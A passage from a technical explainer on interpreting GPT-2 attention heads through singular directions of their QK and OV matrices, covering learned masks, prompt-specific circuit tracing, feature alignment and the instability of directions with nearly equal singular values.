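The indirect-object task uses sentences like the earlier one about Mary and John, which the model should complete with "Mary". In the pronoun task, the model should produce "he" or "she" after a sentence about a named person. In the greater-than task, the model completes the end year of an event, which must be later than the start year. Exact match appears to be the share of prompts on which the masked and original models give the same answer.

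| Task | Directions kept | KL | Exact match | Accuracy, original | Accuracy, masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | 8.7% | 0.21 | 77% | 79% | 70% |
| Pronoun | 3.2% | 0.13 | 86% | 77% | 75% |
| Greater-than | 4.8% | 0.23 | 33% | – | – |

The low match in the greater-than task may exaggerate the damage, because each prompt has many correct end years. The learned masks gave much lower divergences than masks that kept random directions or the directions with the largest singular values. This agrees with the truncation experiments in which ranking by singular value alone did badly.

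The 8.7% covers QK, OV and feed-forward directions together, about 3,200 of 37,000, because the paper's two sparsity measures agree only on that count. The other 91% can't simply be deleted, because a direction with a mask of zero in the OV and feed-forward matrices still operates, but on activations from an altered prompt with a different answer. The masks therefore find the directions that distinguish one prompt from the other and miss those that contribute equally to both. A mask of zero removes a direction completely only in the QK products.

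One direction in head 7 of layer 11 has a singular value of 22 and the top words "herself", "Her" and "hers", yet its mask is almost zero. The tokens that the head attends to overlap with the direction's input side by 0.755 on average in "he" prompts and 0.774 in "she" prompts, so it pushes towards feminine words by nearly the same amount in both. Its top words therefore describe what it writes, even though it does not help choose the pronoun.

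The sign of the overlap also matters. A direction in head 7 of layer 9 has "His", "his" and "He" as its top words. Its average overlap is 0.115 in "he" prompts and −0.453 in "she" prompts, so its main effect is to make masculine words less likely when the person is a woman.

Ahmad and colleagues tested the pronoun directions by replacing their overlaps with the averages from prompts of the other gender. This reversed 83.5% of "he" predictions but only 4.7% of "she" predictions. To reverse every prediction, they had to multiply the directions' singular values by five. The directions clearly influence the pronoun but do not fully control it at their original singular values.

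### Three functions in one head

In the indirect-object task, head 6 of layer 9 attends to names and copies them to the output. Ahmad and colleagues assign separate functions to three of its QK directions.

| Direction | Mask | Proposed function | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 0.53 | Finds the start of the text | Far higher values for the first token than for any other |
| 7th | 0.64 | Separates people from actions | Average of +3.5 for names and −4.4 for verbs |
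| 28th | 0.97 | Highlights named people | 4.1 to 5.7 for first mentions, 0.2 to 1.9 for words such as "of" and "to" |

The 28th direction has the highest mask value of the three but ranks in the middle of the spectrum. The first direction resembles an attention sink and might partly come from the query bias, which the appended 1 brings into the product.

The seventh direction separates names from verbs by about 8 units. After division by √64, that is about one unit of attention score, which multiplies the ratio of a name's softmax weight to a verb's by about 2.7. This helps the head find a name, but not choose Mary over John. The label for the 28th direction is also too simple, because "and" gets values of 2.9 to 3.9, while a repeated "Kevin" gets only 2.1.

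Other labels rest on weaker evidence. In head 0 of layer 10, the 20th direction favors the indirect object in 54% to 59% of prompts, which Ahmad and colleagues interpret as a partial bias towards the correct answer. If the comparison is between the two names, chance would give 50%. In head 1 of layer 9, the 26th direction gives the relevant year its highest value in 91% of greater-than prompts, but its mask is almost zero. Other directions in the head also pick out the year, so a direction can appear to carry a function that the model can perform without it.

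### Directions behind one attention decision

The masks give one set of directions for a whole task. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) instead traces each attention decision in each prompt. The residual stream is the sum of the outputs of all earlier components, so the method can split each attention score by component and singular direction. For a head in layer 9 of GPT-2 small, about 118 components and 64 directions give roughly 7,500 candidate contributions.

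Their method estimates how much each contribution raises the attention weight after the softmax, then removes the most important ones until the weight falls below a threshold. For the indirect-object task, the threshold is 2.5 times an equal share, or 17% in a text of 15 tokens. If a token starts with 80% of the attention and the others share the rest equally, its score must fall from 4 units above theirs to about 1. The removed contributions must therefore account for most of its advantage, although negative contributions elsewhere may offset some of them.

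A component contributes to such a decision by sending a signal, and most signals use a single singular direction. Several components can send signals along different directions, so one direction need not explain the whole score. The total number of signals is still small. In GPT-2 small, the average indirect-object prompt gives a network of 85 nodes connected by 154 signals, compared with 639 under an earlier version of the method. Removing these signals affected the answer more than removing random ones, even though the residual vectors hardly changed.

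Franco and colleagues also tested whether the signals have a describable meaning. They had a language model write a short description of each signal from its 40 strongest examples in a large text collection, then had a language model judge whether the description fit 20 of those examples and 20 random ones. The description fit the strong examples significantly more often than the random ones for 63% of signals in GPT-2 small, 50% in Pythia-160M and 31% in Gemma-2 2B. This comparison checks the descriptions against chance, but it doesn't test the choice of directions, because a random direction would also have strongest examples, and those might share a describable pattern.

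Rotary embeddings may explain part of the decline from GPT-2 to the other two models. Franco and colleagues move the rotations into the token vectors, which keeps every score exact with one decomposition per head. But how a score is divided among directions then depends on the two tokens' positions in the text. For example, a head could have one rotating plane, W_Q with rows (3, 0) and (0, 1), and W_K equal to the identity. If both tokens are (1, 0) and neither has been rotated, the first direction supplies the whole score of 3. If both tokens are moved far enough forward in the text to add a quarter turn, the second direction supplies the whole score, although the score and the distance between the tokens are unchanged. A function that uses one direction at the start of a text can therefore use another later.

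The traces also show the same head using different signals for different prompts. In GPT-2, head 9 of layer 9 copies the correct name whether it comes first or second in the opening clause. When it comes second, earlier heads mark it with a signal described as "second item in a parallel pair". When it comes first, the head relies on more general cues about sentence structure. In a multilingual model, translated prompts involve many of the same components but partly different signals. These results support Lee's proposal that directions inactive on one text are used on others.

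A QK direction can also be active without affecting attention. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) describes a learned query component (not a singular direction) that responds strongly to forms of "to be". On some of these words it has no causal importance, because it affects attention only if an earlier token contains something it matches. The same applies to singular directions.

### Orthogonal directions and overlapping features

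Singular directions are always perpendicular to one another, but the features that a head uses need not be. Suppose a head should match feature a = (1, 0) with itself and feature b = (0.6, 0.8) with itself. The natural product is the sum of the two matches, with rows

(1.36, 0.48), (0.48, 0.64).

The matrix has singular values 1.6 and 0.4, with singular directions (2, 1)/√5 and (1, −2)/√5. Up to scale, the first direction is the sum of the two features and the second is their difference. Neither direction is a feature, so a word list for the first would mix words from both features. A head also has at most d_h singular directions, so if it uses more than d_h features, the decomposition cannot give each feature its own direction. Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that they have no formal justification for treating singular directions as separate functions.

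Franco, Loughridge and Crovella (2026), in *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features*, offer a justification. They prove that if a head should attend exactly when one feature is in the attending token and another is in the attended token, training produces a QK product of rank one. Its left direction is proportional to

Σ^-1 x,

where x is the first feature and Σ is the sum of the outer products of all features that can occur in the attending token. If the features are spread evenly over the space, this direction is x itself. If the only features are a and b from the example and the head looks for a, it is (1, −0.75), which is perpendicular to b and 37 degrees away from a. The head then reads the part of a that b cannot imitate.

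Their second argument is that training can make the features themselves perpendicular. They trained a small model to store features as directions and to attend to chosen pairs. With 100 features in 50 dimensions and 20 chosen pairs, the 40 features in those pairs lined up with singular directions and became nearly perpendicular to one another. The singular values reflected how strongly the head was trained to attend to each pair.

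The small model had room for this, since 40 directions can all be perpendicular in 50 dimensions. It also had only one head. In GPT-2 small, 144 heads and 12 feed-forward layers share a residual stream of 768 dimensions, and features that suit one head may overlap in another, so evidence from real models is more important. In GPT-2 and Pythia, Franco, Loughridge and Crovella found that a few singular directions, often with small singular values, explain a head's attention to a pair of tokens. This sparsity disappeared when they rotated the directions at random. This is good evidence that singular directions are a better choice than arbitrary ones, but it doesn't show that each singular direction is a single feature.

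### Nearly equal singular values

Singular directions can also change a great deal when the matrix barely changes. Compare the matrix with rows

(10.1, 0), (0, 9.9)

and the matrix with rows

(10, 0.1), (0.1, 10).

The two matrices differ by at most 0.1 in each entry, and both have singular values 10.1 and 9.9. But the singular directions of the first are (1, 0) and (0, 1), while those of the second are rotated 45 degrees, to (1, 1)/√2 and (1, −1)/√2. Word lists for the two matrices could look unrelated even though the matrices do almost the same thing.

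Readers raised this objection to Millidge and Black's results, partly because of the misleading plot of the OV spectrum. Millidge and Black agreed that close singular values make directions unstable, but replied that the actual gaps were large enough that instability was not the main cause of their results. If the singular values fall exponentially from 10 to 0.6, each is about 4% below the one before. The same disturbance of 0.1 would then turn the first two directions by about 12 degrees, and the 28th and 29th by about 28 degrees. GPT-2's QK spectra are flatter, so their directions are probably less stable.

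An analyst can cause such disturbances by appending a constant for the biases, folding in the normalization gains or rounding the weights, each of which changes the matrix slightly. The 28th direction that Ahmad and colleagues describe might therefore be a mixture of several directions in a decomposition without the biases. Groups of neighboring directions are more stable, because a disturbance that mixes two of them leaves the plane they span almost unchanged. Franco, Loughridge and Crovella allow for this by letting a feature occupy a subspace spanned by a few singular directions.
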